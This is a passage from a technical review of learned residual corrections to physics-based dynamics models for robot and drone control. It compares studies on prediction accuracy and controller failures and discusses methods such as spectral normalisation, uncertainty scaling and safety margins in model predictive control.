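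The best corrected model's mean error fell from 4.55% in the situation with the least information to 3.67% in the one with the most, or from about 1.1 to 0.9 °C for a room at 24 °C. But with sparse documentation and few sensors, the corrected models were not substantially better than models trained on data alone. Even in the situation with the most information, the paper calls the advantage slight in its results section, though it calls the improvement considerable in its discussion. For one of the two bathrooms, the most accurate model used no physics.

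This is roughly what the theory predicts. A year of readings every 15 minutes gives about 35,000 per room, so data were not scarce. In the situation with the least information, the simulator worked from a few general facts and the weather. The full model also received these inputs, so the simulator's output contained little that the full model couldn't learn on its own.

The simulator was more useful in unusual conditions. When someone left the windows open for several days in March 2021, the corrected network followed the resulting temperature swings fairly well, while the network without physics did not.

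Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues also cut the training data from twelve months to as little as one. The corrected network remained the best, but its lead over the plain network grew with more data, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found for car-following. This trend is weak evidence, because the simulator kept a calibration based on the full year, so even the corrected model with one month of training data drew on information from the other eleven. The error measure also favoured models that predicted a nearly constant temperature, which is why one month of training scored slightly better than two.

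### A car that steers with both axles

Teng (2025), in *Correcting Nominal Models with Learned Residuals for Aggressive Real-Time Control*, ran all three kinds of model in closed loop on a simulated robot car with 68 centimetres between its axles and steering at both ends. The base model computes the car's motion from its geometry and leaves out mass, friction and tyre slip. It therefore predicts that the car reaches its new rate of turn the instant its steering angle changes and achieves every commanded acceleration in full.

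The learned correction is a recurrent network that takes the last eight states and actions as input. Teng collected training data by driving around random tracks with the base model, then tested the controllers on nine new tracks. In some runs, the base model had the wrong distances between the car's centre of mass and its axles.

| Model used by the planner | Mean distance from path | Lap time |
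|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.24 | 18.2 |
| Base model, wrong axle distances | 2.05 | 19.2 |
| Corrected model | 0.57 | 15.6 |
| Corrected model, wrong axle distances | 0.63 | 16.1 |
| Full model | 0.52 | 18.2 |

The units are presumably metres and seconds. The correction cut the distance from the path by 54% and the lap time by 14%. It also offset most of the harm from the wrong axle distances.

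Those wrong distances were a fairly mild error, however. If $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances to the front and rear axles, and $\delta_f$ and $\delta_r$ are the steering angles, the base model's rate of turn at speed $v$ is

$$\frac{v\cos\beta}{l_f+l_r}\,(\tan\delta_f-\tan\delta_r),\qquad \tan\beta=\frac{l_f\tan\delta_r+l_r\tan\delta_f}{l_f+l_r}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. Teng shifted the centre of mass 14 centimetres backwards and left the sum $l_f+l_r$ unchanged, so the predicted rate of turn stayed nearly the same but $\beta$ changed. With the front wheels turned 20 degrees one way and the rear wheels 20 degrees the other, $\beta$ should be zero, but the wrong distances make it about 9 degrees. That error is enough to take the car well off its path, but the model still correctly predicts that steering left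 turns the car left. The test therefore shows that a correction can compensate for a wrong constant, but not that it can compensate for a model that predicts the effect of steering in the wrong direction.

The way Teng connected the correction to the planner also makes it safer. At every step of a plan, the planner approximates the motion as $Ax+Bu+C$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the base model, and the network only adds to the offset $C$. The predicted effect of a command within each calculation therefore comes entirely from the physics, and the network cannot reverse its sign. (The planner recalculates the offset after revising its commands, so the network can still influence the plan indirectly.)

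With the full model, the car stayed closest to the path on average, but it took 17% longer per lap than with the corrected model and failed to complete one of the tracks. A slower car can follow a path more easily, so judging the models only by distance from the path would wrongly favor the full model. The full model was better than the corrected model at predicting acceleration but worse at predicting the rate of turn.

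One unfinished track out of nine is weak evidence about reliability, because a single failure would fall on the full model half the time even if the two models were equally reliable. The full model may also have been at a disadvantage in the planner. Teng says it supplied only an offset, with no base model, and an offset contains no information about how a command changes the motion. Its slow laps may therefore have come partly from how the planner used it rather than from its predictions.

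### Earlier work on a microrobot, a maze and throwing

*Residual Model Learning for Microrobot Control* (Gruenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a more striking example of a full model that failed in use. The paper studied a four-legged robot that is 4.5 centimetres long and weighs less than 1.5 grams. Flexible joints connect its motors to its legs, and simulating them accurately is very slow. The pandemic had closed the lab, so a detailed simulation was used in place of the real robot. The base model replaced the flexible joints with rigid legs on simple hinges.

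The structure is serial because their network converts the motor voltages into the torques that make the rigid model move as the flexible one would, instead of adding a correction to the predicted motion. The network needed 12 seconds of data, recorded while the robot moved its legs in free space. The full model had ten times as much data, but it also had to learn what happens when a foot hits the ground, which the rigid-body simulator already computes.

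Gruenstein and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train walking and turning controllers inside each model, and transferred them to the detailed simulation. Controllers trained in the corrected model kept most of their performance, while those trained in the base model earned low or negative rewards. Controllers trained in the full model earned rewards orders of magnitude higher than with any other method while inside that model, but almost nothing after the transfer, because they had learned to exploit the model's errors, as a planner can.

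This result supports building in physics, but it supports additive corrections less directly. The tasks were also scored by reward, so a robot that fell over could score about the same as one that shuffled on the spot.

Ota, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Learning for Complex and Real-Time Physical Problem Solving using Augmented Simulation*, used an additive correction to control a marble in a real tilting circular maze. They first fitted four friction constants in a physics engine, then trained a Gaussian process on the remaining error and used the sum of the two predictions in MPC. The system learned to bring the marble to the centre after a few minutes of practice.

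The best-known early system is probably TossingBot, a throwing robot that Zeng and colleagues presented in 2019. It adds a learned correction to the release velocity that a ballistic formula gives. Gruenstein and colleagues group it with methods that correct an action, as the five-ball juggling robot does, so its success is not evidence about planning with a corrected model. Since then, researchers have tested learned corrections on real legged robots and counted how often the robots failed.

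### Racing on wheels and legs

*RACER* (Liu, Eisman and colleagues, 2026) races a four-legged robot with a wheel on each foot. Ten times a second, a planner chooses a forward speed and a turn rate, and a separate learned controller moves the legs and wheels to achieve them. The base model assumes that the controller achieves them almost perfectly. This is nearly true at low speed, but in fast corners the tyres slip and the motors reach their limits.

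Liu and colleagues trained the correction, a five-layer network, on 10 million simulated transitions and then on about 400 from the real robot. They tested the planner on the robot with and without the correction, in three runs of three laps at each speed limit.

| Speed limit | Clean laps, base model | Clean laps, corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
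| 3.2 m/s | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Laps within a run are not independent, so counting runs is safer. At the two higher limits, none of the six runs with the base model produced a clean lap, while each of the six with the correction produced three. If the models were equally reliable, the chance of all six failures falling on the base model would be about 1 in 900, so the correction clearly prevented failures in these runs.

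An engineer could also have prevented most of these failures by driving slowly. At the lowest speed limit, the base model was faster than the corrected one, averaging 1.49 metres per second against 1.21, though it lost two laps. The correction let the robot race at speeds where the base model no longer worked.

The study shows how much the result depends on how the correction is trained, though it has no full model. Liu and colleagues chose stiffness settings for the real robot's joints that differed from the simulated value of 70 by 0, 30 or 50 units. They then compared three ways of training the correction, using three random starts for each.

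| Difference in joint setting | Simulation, then limited adjustment | Simulation, then free adjustment | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 9 laps | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 30 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 50 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The limited adjustment keeps the weights $W_0$ learned in simulation fixed and uses the real data to train a product of two thin matrices that is added to them, giving $W_0+\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$. A small $r$, here 6, limits how the weights can change. With free adjustment, the network could fit the 400 real transitions more closely but lost more of what it had learned in simulation.

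All three columns use the same base model and form of correction, but their results range from 9 laps to none. The 3 laps in the bottom right cell apparently all came from one of the three trained networks. The ball-and-paddle trials didn't measure this variation between networks. About 400 transitions were too few to learn even the residual for a machine this fast.

### When the fault lies outside the dynamics model

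A correction to the dynamics can't prevent a fall that has another cause. In *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used MPC to control a 12-kilogram walking robot. The base model treats the robot as a single rigid body. A separate rule sets where and when each foot lands, assuming flat ground and feet that don't slip.

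The correction to the dynamics is the residual, smoothed to remove fast fluctuations. The planner holds this correction constant over its 0.1-second horizon. On the real robot, a network estimates the correction from the joint and motion sensors. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the footsteps.

The researchers hung a 6-kilogram weight on the real robot's head and then pushed the robot. With the base model alone, the robot failed under the weight. With the dynamics correction, it carried the weight but began to sway and failed when pushed. With both networks, it carried the weight and withstood the push. The results give one outcome for each controller and condition, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't establish failure rates.

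For those, Kim and colleagues ran 100 simulations per condition on rough ground, with loads listed as 1.75, 2 and 2.25 times the robot's mass. (The paper calls this the payload, but it may be the total mass.)

| Controller | Success at 1.75 | Success at 2 | Success at 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41% | 25% | 0% |
| Base model with an online dynamics correction | 39% | 30% | 14% |
| Base model with learned footsteps | 71% | 72% | 0% |
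| Learned footsteps and dynamics correction | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Learned controller with no MPC | 59% | 40% | 28% |

The online correction in the second row comes from earlier work by another group and fits the recent error while the robot walks. At the two lighter loads, its success rates are too close to the base model's to distinguish. Better footsteps helped much more, which suggests that most of the falls at those loads came from where the robot put its feet. But at the heaviest load, learned footsteps alone never succeeded, and adding the dynamics correction raised success to 58%.

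The same kind of correction can be almost useless or decisive, depending on what limits the robot. The last row is a controller that maps sensor readings directly to actions, not a full model in a planner, so its failures are not evidence about how a planner would perform with a learned model.

### Which studies count failures

Listing the tests side by side shows how little of this evidence compares failures under a full model and a corrected model.

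| Study | Models compared | Prediction test | Closed-loop test | What it reports about failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, pushing | Base, corrected, full | Yes | Replanning, but the full-model comparison ran plans without feedback | Success rates, with different training data for the two models |
| Tanveer and colleagues, soft robots | Base, corrected, full | Yes | None | Diverging predictions only |
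| Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues, apartment | Base, corrected, full | Yes | None | Nothing |
| Teng, simulated car | Base, corrected, full | Yes | Nine tracks | Mainly tracking error and lap time, with one unfinished track noted |
| Gruenstein and colleagues, simulated microrobot | Base, corrected, full | Yes | Walking and turning | Reward only |
| Liu and colleagues, wheeled robot | Base, corrected | Yes | Laps on the real robot | Counts clean laps |
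| Kim and colleagues, walking robot | Base, corrected, learned controller | None | Real robot and simulation | Counts successes |

There is good evidence that a learned correction can prevent failures that occur with the base model alone. In hardware tests, Liu and colleagues' robot finished laps that it could not finish without the correction, and the results at the heaviest load in Kim and colleagues' simulations also support the claim. Both studies used the base model outside the conditions it suited, and the correction extended the range of speeds or loads that the robot could handle.

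There is much less evidence that corrected models make control more reliable than full models do. The microrobot's controllers did badly after training in a full model, and Teng's car did not finish one track, but neither study measured a failure rate. None of the seven studies trained a full and a corrected model on the same data and then counted controller failures, as the ball-and-paddle study did. Corrected models did better in their prediction tests when data were scarce or conditions changed, so it is plausible that they would also lead to fewer failures. But prediction error is an unreliable guide to failures, and in the apartment study even the advantage in prediction nearly disappeared.

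Liu and colleagues' racing robot would be good for settling the question. A full model could learn from the same 10 million simulated and 400 real transitions and drive the same track. If it failed one lap in ten and the corrected model failed none, about 60 independent laps with each model, preferably spread over several separately trained networks, would be enough to distinguish them.

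## Limiting what the learned correction can do

A learned correction can make a sound base model worse where training data are missing. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* reports an example in which a simulated off-road vehicle had ten seconds to reach a goal across uneven ground. Its base model left out the sideways and turning accelerations caused by the terrain, and a Gaussian process learned them as the vehicle drove. The vehicle reached the goal in 111 of 135 runs (82.2%) with the base model alone. With the learned correction, it succeeded in 98 runs (72.6%) when the learner recorded data at every command, and in 92 (68.1%) when it recorded data at every tenth command. It always succeeded with the exact correction, so the additional failures came from errors in the learned one.

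Each controller faced the same 135 situations. With frequent data, the base model succeeded in 18 runs where the corrected model failed, and the reverse happened in only 5. The runs share 45 pairs of start and goal, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The paper's tentative explanation is poor coverage, since the correction was learned from places the vehicle had already been, but the planner needed it for places further along the route. With this kernel, a Gaussian process's correction shrinks toward zero far from its data, leaving only the physics model. The correction therefore presumably did harm in states close enough to the data for it to be active but too far away for it to be accurate. The planner also applied the full predicted correction, however uncertain it was.

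When the planner favoured routes that would yield data useful later in the task, success rose to 91.9% with frequent data and 95.6% with sparse data. But useful data can be dangerous to collect. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) gives the example of a drone that has to land faster than a human expert can fly it. To collect the data, the drone must land at increasing speeds without crashing. Engineers therefore also limit the correction itself, so that it does less harm where it is wrong.

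### A limit on how fast the correction can change

*Neural Lander* limits the correction's Lipschitz constant, its largest slope. To see why this matters, start with the controller. Shi and colleagues combine the drone's velocity error and position error into one quantity, $s=\dot{\tilde p}+\Lambda\tilde p$, where $\tilde p$ is the distance from the planned path and $\Lambda$ is a gain. If $s$ goes to zero, so does $\tilde p$. The controller asks the rotors for the force

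$$f_d=m\dot v_r-K_v s-mg-\hat f_a,$$

where $v_r$ is a velocity that leads back to the path, $K_v$ is a second gain, and $\hat f_a$ is the network's estimate of the unmodelled force $f_a$. Substituting this into Newton's law leaves

$$m\dot s+K_v s=f_a-\hat f_a .$$

The left side describes a mass that slows through friction and settles by itself. The right side is the network's error, the only thing that keeps pushing the drone off its path.

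The network also takes the motor command as an input, but the controller has not yet computed it, so it uses the previous one. Suppose the drone needs 14 newtons of upward force, and the network predicts extra lift that depends on the thrust. The new thrust is 14 minus the lift predicted for the old thrust. If the predicted lift rises by 0.2 newtons for each newton of thrust, an error of 1 newton in the old thrust becomes −0.2 in the new one, then 0.04, and shrinks toward zero. If it rises by 1.5 newtons per newton, the error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and the commands diverge.

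For four motors, the condition for convergence is

$$\sigma(B_0^{-1})\cdot L<1 .$$

The matrix $B_0$ converts squared motor speeds into thrust and three turning forces, and $\sigma(B_0^{-1})$ is the most the motor commands can change per unit change in those forces. $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. Each round of the calculation multiplies an error in the command by at most the product $\sigma(B_0^{-1})L$. If this product is below 1 and the drone's state is held fixed, the commands converge to a single answer.

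The same condition also protects the drone from the worst error in the one-number machine, an estimate $\hat b$ with the wrong sign. If $L$ satisfies the condition, the learned force responds less strongly to the motors than the rotors' own thrust does. Increasing motor speed therefore always increases the upward force along the rotor axis in the corrected model, as it does in the physics model. The condition is stricter than the calculation requires, because the learned force changes only the thrust, while $\sigma(B_0^{-1})$ depends on whatever the motors control most weakly, typically the drone's rotation about its vertical axis.

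### Spectral normalisation

Shi and colleagues enforce the limit layer by layer. Their network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ and applying ReLU, a function whose slope never exceeds 1. The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the network's slope cannot exceed the product of its matrices' spectral norms. For example, if five matrices each have a spectral norm of 3, the slope could be as high as 243.

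Spectral normalisation rescales each of the $n$ matrices during training:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}\,\gamma^{1/n}.$$

Each matrix then stretches by at most $\gamma^{1/n}$, so the network's slope is at most $\gamma$, a number the engineer picks in advance. This holds for every input, including those far from the training data. The actual slope is often well below the limit, because the direction one layer stretches the most rarely lines up with the direction the next layer stretches the most, so the method can restrict the network more than $\gamma$ suggests. *Learning on the Fly* (2025), which learns a quadrotor's residual acceleration, instead adds the spectral norm to the training loss as a penalty. This discourages steep slopes but sets no fixed maximum.

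### What the landing tests showed

In the first test, Shi and colleagues averaged results over ten flights in which the drone rose to one metre and then landed. With the correction set to zero, the ground effect left the drone 0.13 metres above its target height. The learned correction eliminated this error and reduced sideways drift by as much as 90%. A drone hovering at that height hasn't landed, so the result is close to showing that the correction prevents failures as well as reducing tracking error.

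Simpler corrections were not good enough. Using a constant force as the correction caused a large error at take-off, as one might expect when the true force depends on height. A linear function of the inputs reduced the height error, but not enough for the drone to land.

In the second test, the drone flew around an ellipse every ten seconds, partly over a table and partly beyond its edge. A network retrained on flights near the table reduced the height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. Only the normalised network predicted forces that changed sharply at the table's edge, although a limit on slope might be expected to blur the sudden loss of lift there.

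Shi and colleagues also flew the drone with a network trained without normalisation. They report that the network could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash. This is direct evidence that an unlimited correction can cause a controller to fail, but they do not report how many flights they tried or how many crashed.

Shi and colleagues also compared the two networks at vertical speeds between −2 and −1 metres per second, outside the −1 to 1 range covered by the training flights. The normalised network's predictions were much smoother, and from this they conclude that it generalises to new conditions. The comparison includes no measured forces at those speeds, so although it shows that the correction stays smooth there, which matters for stability, it doesn't show whether the correction is accurate.

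### What the theorem assumes

The paper proves that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)\,\big(\lambda_{\min}(K_v)-L\rho\big)} .$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of each gain matrix, or the gain itself if there is only one. The number $\epsilon_m$ is the network's largest error over all the states and commands that can occur. The term $L\rho$ accounts for the error added by giving the network an old command, where $\rho$ limits how much the command changes between steps.

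The product of the two gains acts like the stiffness of a spring holding the drone to its path. If it is 10 newtons per metre and $L\rho$ is negligible, the drone can settle up to 14 centimetres from the path when the worst error is 1.4 newtons, and up to 3 centimetres when the worst error is 0.3 newtons.

The theorem takes $\epsilon_m$ as given. Flight data can show the size of the error in the recorded states, but $\epsilon_m$ has to cover the unrecorded ones too. Shi and colleagues support the assumption by observing that deep networks generalise well to new cases drawn from nearly the same distribution as the training data. That observation concerns typical errors in familiar conditions, so it doesn't establish the bound on the worst error in any condition that the theorem requires.

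The slope limit partly fills this gap. If the true force also has a limited slope, $L_f$, then the error at a distance $d$ from a recorded state exceeds the error at that state by at most $(L+L_f)d$. An engineer knows $L$ but has to guess $L_f$, which may be very large near the edge of a table.

With the correction set to zero, $L$ is zero as well, and $\epsilon_m$ becomes the largest value of the whole unmodelled force, $F$. The theorem still holds, so the physics model already has a stability guarantee of this kind without any learning. The correction improves it only if

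$$\epsilon_m<F\left(1-\frac{L\rho}{\lambda_{\min}(K_v)}\right),$$

which requires a lower *worst* error. A network that removes 90% of the force in nearly every state but is off by $F$ in one unvisited state makes the guaranteed limit slightly worse, even though the drone flies much better on most days.

The assumption about $\rho$ is also stronger than it looks. It limits the change in command from one step to the next to at most $\rho$ times the size of $s$, so a drone exactly on its path would never change its motor speeds. That is reasonable in a steady hover but not on a curve. The paper's informal argument supports only the weaker claim that the changes stay small. Allowing for a small constant change $c$ would add $Lc$ to $\epsilon_m$. The theorem would still hold with a somewhat larger final error, and a small $L$ would limit this increase too.

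### Neural Lander's method in unfamiliar flight

In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) tested the method again on a different drone, with a smaller network that corrects only the vertical motion. They trained the network on landings over flat ground, then flew the drone in three tasks. They also tried an extended state observer, a standard tool that needs no training. It runs the physics model alongside the drone, compares the predicted position with the measured one, and treats a persistent difference as the effect of an unknown force. The controller then cancels that force. The table gives the mean height error in centimetres, over five trials of each landing and five laps of the figure-eight.

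| Controller | Familiar landing | Landing beside a slope | Fast figure-eight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.95 | Not reported | 4.08 |
| Network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

In the familiar landing, the network cut the error by 77%, which supports the original result. In fast flight, it made the error about a third larger than with no correction. Five laps are only modest evidence for the size of that increase, but one would expect an increase from a network trained only on slow landings.

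A slope limit can't prevent this kind of harm. It keeps the correction from changing abruptly, which mainly prevents instability, but a smooth correction can still be wrong and push the drone off its path. Even a constant correction, whose Lipschitz constant is zero, can be wrong by any amount.

Combining the observer with the network gave the best landings in familiar conditions, because the observer had to estimate only what the network missed. But in both unfamiliar tasks, the observer did better on average without the network. After the researchers retrained the network on 30 seconds of fast flight, the combination had the lowest error in fast flight too, at 0.89 centimetres. Another published design, which replaces the observer entirely with a network, became unstable and could not finish the figure-eight.

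The researchers also varied the slope limit for the combined controller. They had rescaled the network's inputs and outputs by their typical variation, so a limit of 1 means roughly that a typical change in the inputs can change the output by at most a typical amount.

| Slope limit | Familiar landing (cm) | Landing beside a slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
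| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

A very tight limit left the network unable to fit the ground effect, while a loose one made it too sensitive to noise and new conditions. The best value was lower for the unfamiliar landing than for the familiar one, so an engineer who tunes the limit on familiar flights will probably set it too high. The individual numbers are rough. Each comes from five trials, and in five of the eight cells the standard deviation is above 2 centimetres, probably because of one or two bad landings.

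*Neural-ESO* also has a stability theorem, which doesn't need the assumption about $\epsilon_m$. The theorem assumes instead that the true force changes no faster than some rate $L_1$, so that the observer can keep up with it. It then bounds how fast the observer's target changes by the sum of $L_1$ and a term proportional to the network's slope limit. That sum is smallest when the slope limit is zero, which means using no network. The theorem therefore shows that a network with a small enough slope is safe to add, but even a perfect network would not improve the guarantee.

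### A penalty on added energy

The training loss can also limit the learned correction by penalizing some corrections more than others. Kübel, Krauss and colleagues (2026) do this in *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC*, for a drone with four rotors that tilt so that it can hold any orientation. They recorded 15 minutes of flight under MPC with the physics model, then trained a small network to predict the residual acceleration.

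For each recorded state, training runs the base model and the corrected model one step ahead and compares the drone's kinetic and potential energy in the two predictions. If the corrected model predicts more energy, the loss rises in proportion to the difference. If it predicts less, nothing happens. With $a'$ for the measured residual acceleration and $\tilde a$ for the network's output, the loss is

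$$\|a'-\tilde a\|^2+1000\cdot\max(0,\Delta E).$$

Over a short step $\Delta t$, the energy difference for a drone of mass $m$ works out as

$$\Delta E=m\,\Delta t\;v\cdot\tilde a+\tfrac12 m\,\Delta t^2\big(\|\tilde a\|^2+g\,\tilde a_z\big),$$

where $v$ is the velocity predicted by the base model and $\tilde a_z$ is the upward part of the correction. For a moving drone the first term usually dominates. A correction that speeds the drone up incurs the penalty, while one that slows it down, like air drag, is free. Kübel and colleagues reason that a drone with less energy is less sensitive to errors in the model.

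They compared three controllers that differed only in the model and its training. The figures are mean position errors in metres.

| Controller | Holding two poses | Flying a circle |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with physics only | 0.1283 | 0.1593 |
| MPC with unpenalised correction | 0.0806 | 0.1268 |
| MPC with penalised correction | 0.0816 | 0.1072 |

Averaged over three flight scenarios, the penalised correction lowered the error by 23% compared with physics alone, from 0.1466 to 0.1122 metres. The "up to 15%" advantage over the unpenalised correction comes from the circular flight. When the drone held a pose, the penalty made the result about 1% worse. Most of the improvement over the physics model therefore came from having a correction at all. The penalised version flew more smoothly between poses, with smaller sudden changes in acceleration. The paper reports no failures for any of the controllers,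 so the test doesn't show whether the penalty makes failures less likely.

The penalty also makes the network less likely to learn the ground effect, which is a real upward force. For a drone at rest, the first term is zero, and an upward correction raises the predicted energy while a moderate downward one lowers it. If a true lift of 1 metre per second squared acts for a 0.1-second step, predicting it adds about 0.054 joules per kilogram. In standard units, the weight of 1,000 makes this a penalty of 54 for a one-kilogram drone, while leaving the lift out adds only 1 to the loss. On those figures, training would suppress the lift almost completely.

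A model that predicts less energy also doesn't necessarily lead to gentler control. If the model underestimates the lift, the planner commands more thrust than the drone needs, just as an underestimate of $b$ made the one-number controller push too hard. Like other training penalties, this one doesn't limit the model outside the recorded states.

### Scaling the correction by its uncertainty

The off-road vehicle's planner gave its correction the same weight everywhere. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* instead reduces the correction where little evidence supports it. The robot is a quadruped with an arm. A fixed, previously trained controller moves the legs, while MPC steers the arm and sends walking commands to the leg controller. The base model assumes that the body follows these commands in a simple way, and an approximate Gaussian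 process learns the residual as the robot moves.

At each step of a plan, the learner supplies a predicted residual $\hat\mu$ of size $m$ and an uncertainty radius $r$ in the same units. The planner adds $\eta\hat\mu$ to the base model's prediction, where

$$\eta=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac rm\right).$$

The planner in effect applies the smallest correction within the radius of the predicted residual. If the predicted residual is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.8 and the planner applies a correction of 0.4. If the radius is instead 0.5 or more, $\eta$ is zero and the planner uses the physics model alone.

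The paper proves that the resulting prediction is never worse than the base model's. With a single number, the reason is easy to see. If the true residual $\mu$ is within 0.1 of 0.5, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The base model's error is $\mu$, and a correction of 0.4 leaves $\mu-0.4$, which is between 0 and 0.2. For several dimensions, the squared error after correction is

$$\|\mu-\eta\hat\mu\|^2=\|\mu\|^2-2\eta\,\hat\mu\cdot\mu+\eta^2m^2 .$$

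Because $\mu$ lies within $r$ of $\hat\mu$, the product $\hat\mu\cdot\mu$ is at least $m(m-r)$. Substituting $\eta m=m-r$ gives

$$\|\mu-\eta\hat\mu\|^2\le\|\mu\|^2-(m-r)^2$$

whenever $m$ is larger than $r$. The guarantee has a cost, since even a perfectly accurate prediction leaves an error of $r$.

The method depends on $\mu$ being within $r$ of $\hat\mu$. To prove this, the paper assumes that a weighted sum of randomly chosen cosine waves (64 in the experiments) can represent the residual exactly, and that the robot's movements keep supplying information about every weight. Under these assumptions, missing data is hardly a problem, because enough data from one region determines the correction everywhere. If the waves can't represent the residual exactly, the learner may assign low uncertainty to regions the robot has never visited, because a few seconds of varied movement can determine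 64 weights for each part of the motion.

The radius must also have the right scale, which the engineer sets in practice because the formula contains constants that are unknown for a real robot, such as a limit on the error in the learned weights. The guarantee doesn't cover sudden pushes, because $\mu$ is the *average* residual in routine conditions, including steady contact with a door or an object. To handle pushes, the system estimates how likely conditions are to be unusual, learns less from such data, and shifts towards a cautious model in which the body stays where it is.

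In a simulated arm-tracking task, the scaled correction removed 72–85% of the squared residual over a one-second prediction. A rival method that learned online without this scaling repeatedly did worse than no correction. Across six combinations of arm and mounting position, the tracking error was 1–2 centimetres with the scaled correction, 4–6 with the rival method and 4–10 with the base model. It is unclear how much the scaling contributed, because the two learning methods also differ in how they treat unusual data and the paper doesn't test its own method with $\eta$ fixed at 1.

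The lemma covers only prediction error in individual steps, and the paper leaves a stability guarantee for the full loop to future work.

### Planning with a safety margin

An older approach leaves the correction at full strength and uses its uncertainty to keep the machine away from danger. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, fit a Gaussian process to the base model's error and carry its variance forward through the plan along with the predicted state. Each predicted state then has a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$, which describes how far the machine might be from the mean. If the machine must satisfy $h^\top x\le b$, the planner requires

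$$h^\top\mu_i\le b-q\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_i h},$$

where $q$ depends on the accepted risk. A value of 2 corresponds to a 2.28% chance of crossing the limit at that step.

Their first example is a simulated underwater vehicle with a linear base model that omits the nonlinear friction of the water. The vehicle must raise its nose by 30 degrees without letting the angle fall more than 10 degrees below its target. The learner starts with no useful data about the friction, so the later part of the first plan is uncertain and the planner keeps a margin from the limit. If the predicted angle had a standard deviation of 3 degrees, for instance, it could fall only 4 degrees below the target. As the learner collects data along the route, the variance shrinks and the planner can use more of the permitted range.

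Uncertainty builds up from step to step, so the margin would quickly become too large if the planner ignored feedback. Hewing and colleagues therefore include a simple feedback rule in the predictions, because the controller will correct some of the deviation as it occurs. They also treat the future state at each step as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. With these simplifications, they gain speed but lose strict guarantees. With further approximations, the method ran on miniature racing cars, choosing a new command every 20 milliseconds.

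Wang and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, distinguish this use of a Gaussian process from control that uses only its mean. The off-road planner was using only the mean when its correction did harm. It had an estimate of its own uncertainty but didn't use it to limit the correction or to keep a margin. But a margin would not have made the correction more accurate. It only helps prevent the vehicle from crossing limits that the engineer has specified, and a vehicle can miss its goal without crossing any of them.

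More recent methods relax the assumption of normally distributed errors or check the uncertainty against data. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) trains a generative model to produce the range of likely residuals for a car near the limit of its grip, and tightens the planner's constraints according to their spread. The measured residuals were not normally distributed, but the controller still approximates its margin from their standard deviation.

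*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) trains a network to estimate the model's error, then calibrates the estimate so that it covers the true error with a chosen probability. For each planned state and command, the calibration gives more weight to similar recorded cases. This comes closest to providing the error bound that *Neural Lander* had to assume, although the bound holds with high probability rather than always. The method also assumes that the error changes smoothly between nearby states, which would not be true for a drone crossing the edge of a table for the first time.

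## Using the physics model as a separate safety check

In all of these methods, the learned correction still influences the prediction used to decide whether a plan is safe. A controller can instead use the corrected model to compare plans, but accept a plan only if the base model, with a margin for its own error, predicts that the machine will stay within its limits. If the margin is large enough, a bad correction can make the machine slow or clumsy but can't push it past a limit.

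### One plan, two predictions

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, write the true machine as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+g(x_t,u_t).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ form the base model, and $g$ is the residual. The engineer doesn't need to know $g$, but must supply a set $W$ containing every value $g$ can take for the permitted states and commands.

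At each time step, the planner runs the same commands through both models, starting from the measured state:

$$\tilde x_{i+1}=A\tilde x_i+Bu_i+r(\tilde x_i,u_i),\qquad \bar x_{i+1}=A\bar x_i+Bu_i .$$

The cost depends on $\tilde x$, the prediction that includes the learned correction $r$. The safety constraints apply only to $\bar x$, the base model's prediction:

$$\bar x_i\in X\ominus R_i,\qquad u_i\in U\ominus KR_i .$$

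$X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and commands. $R_i$ contains every deviation from the base model's prediction that could build up in $i$ steps, and the symbol $\ominus$ means shrinking a set until any such deviation still fits inside the original. The matrix $K$ is a simple feedback rule that counteracts deviations as they occur, so

$$R_i=W\oplus(A+BK)W\oplus\dots\oplus(A+BK)^{i-1}W,$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The plan must also end in a terminal set, a region in which the feedback rule alone can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely, whatever values in $W$ the residual takes.

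### A position limit with a margin

This example returns to the one-number machine, with $a=1.2$ and $b=1$. Its position $x$, in metres, must stay between −1 and 1, and its commands must also lie between −1 and 1. The engineer knows that the residual never moves the machine by more than 0.1 metres per step. With $K=-0.7$, feedback halves any deviation at each step, since $1.2-0.7=0.5$.

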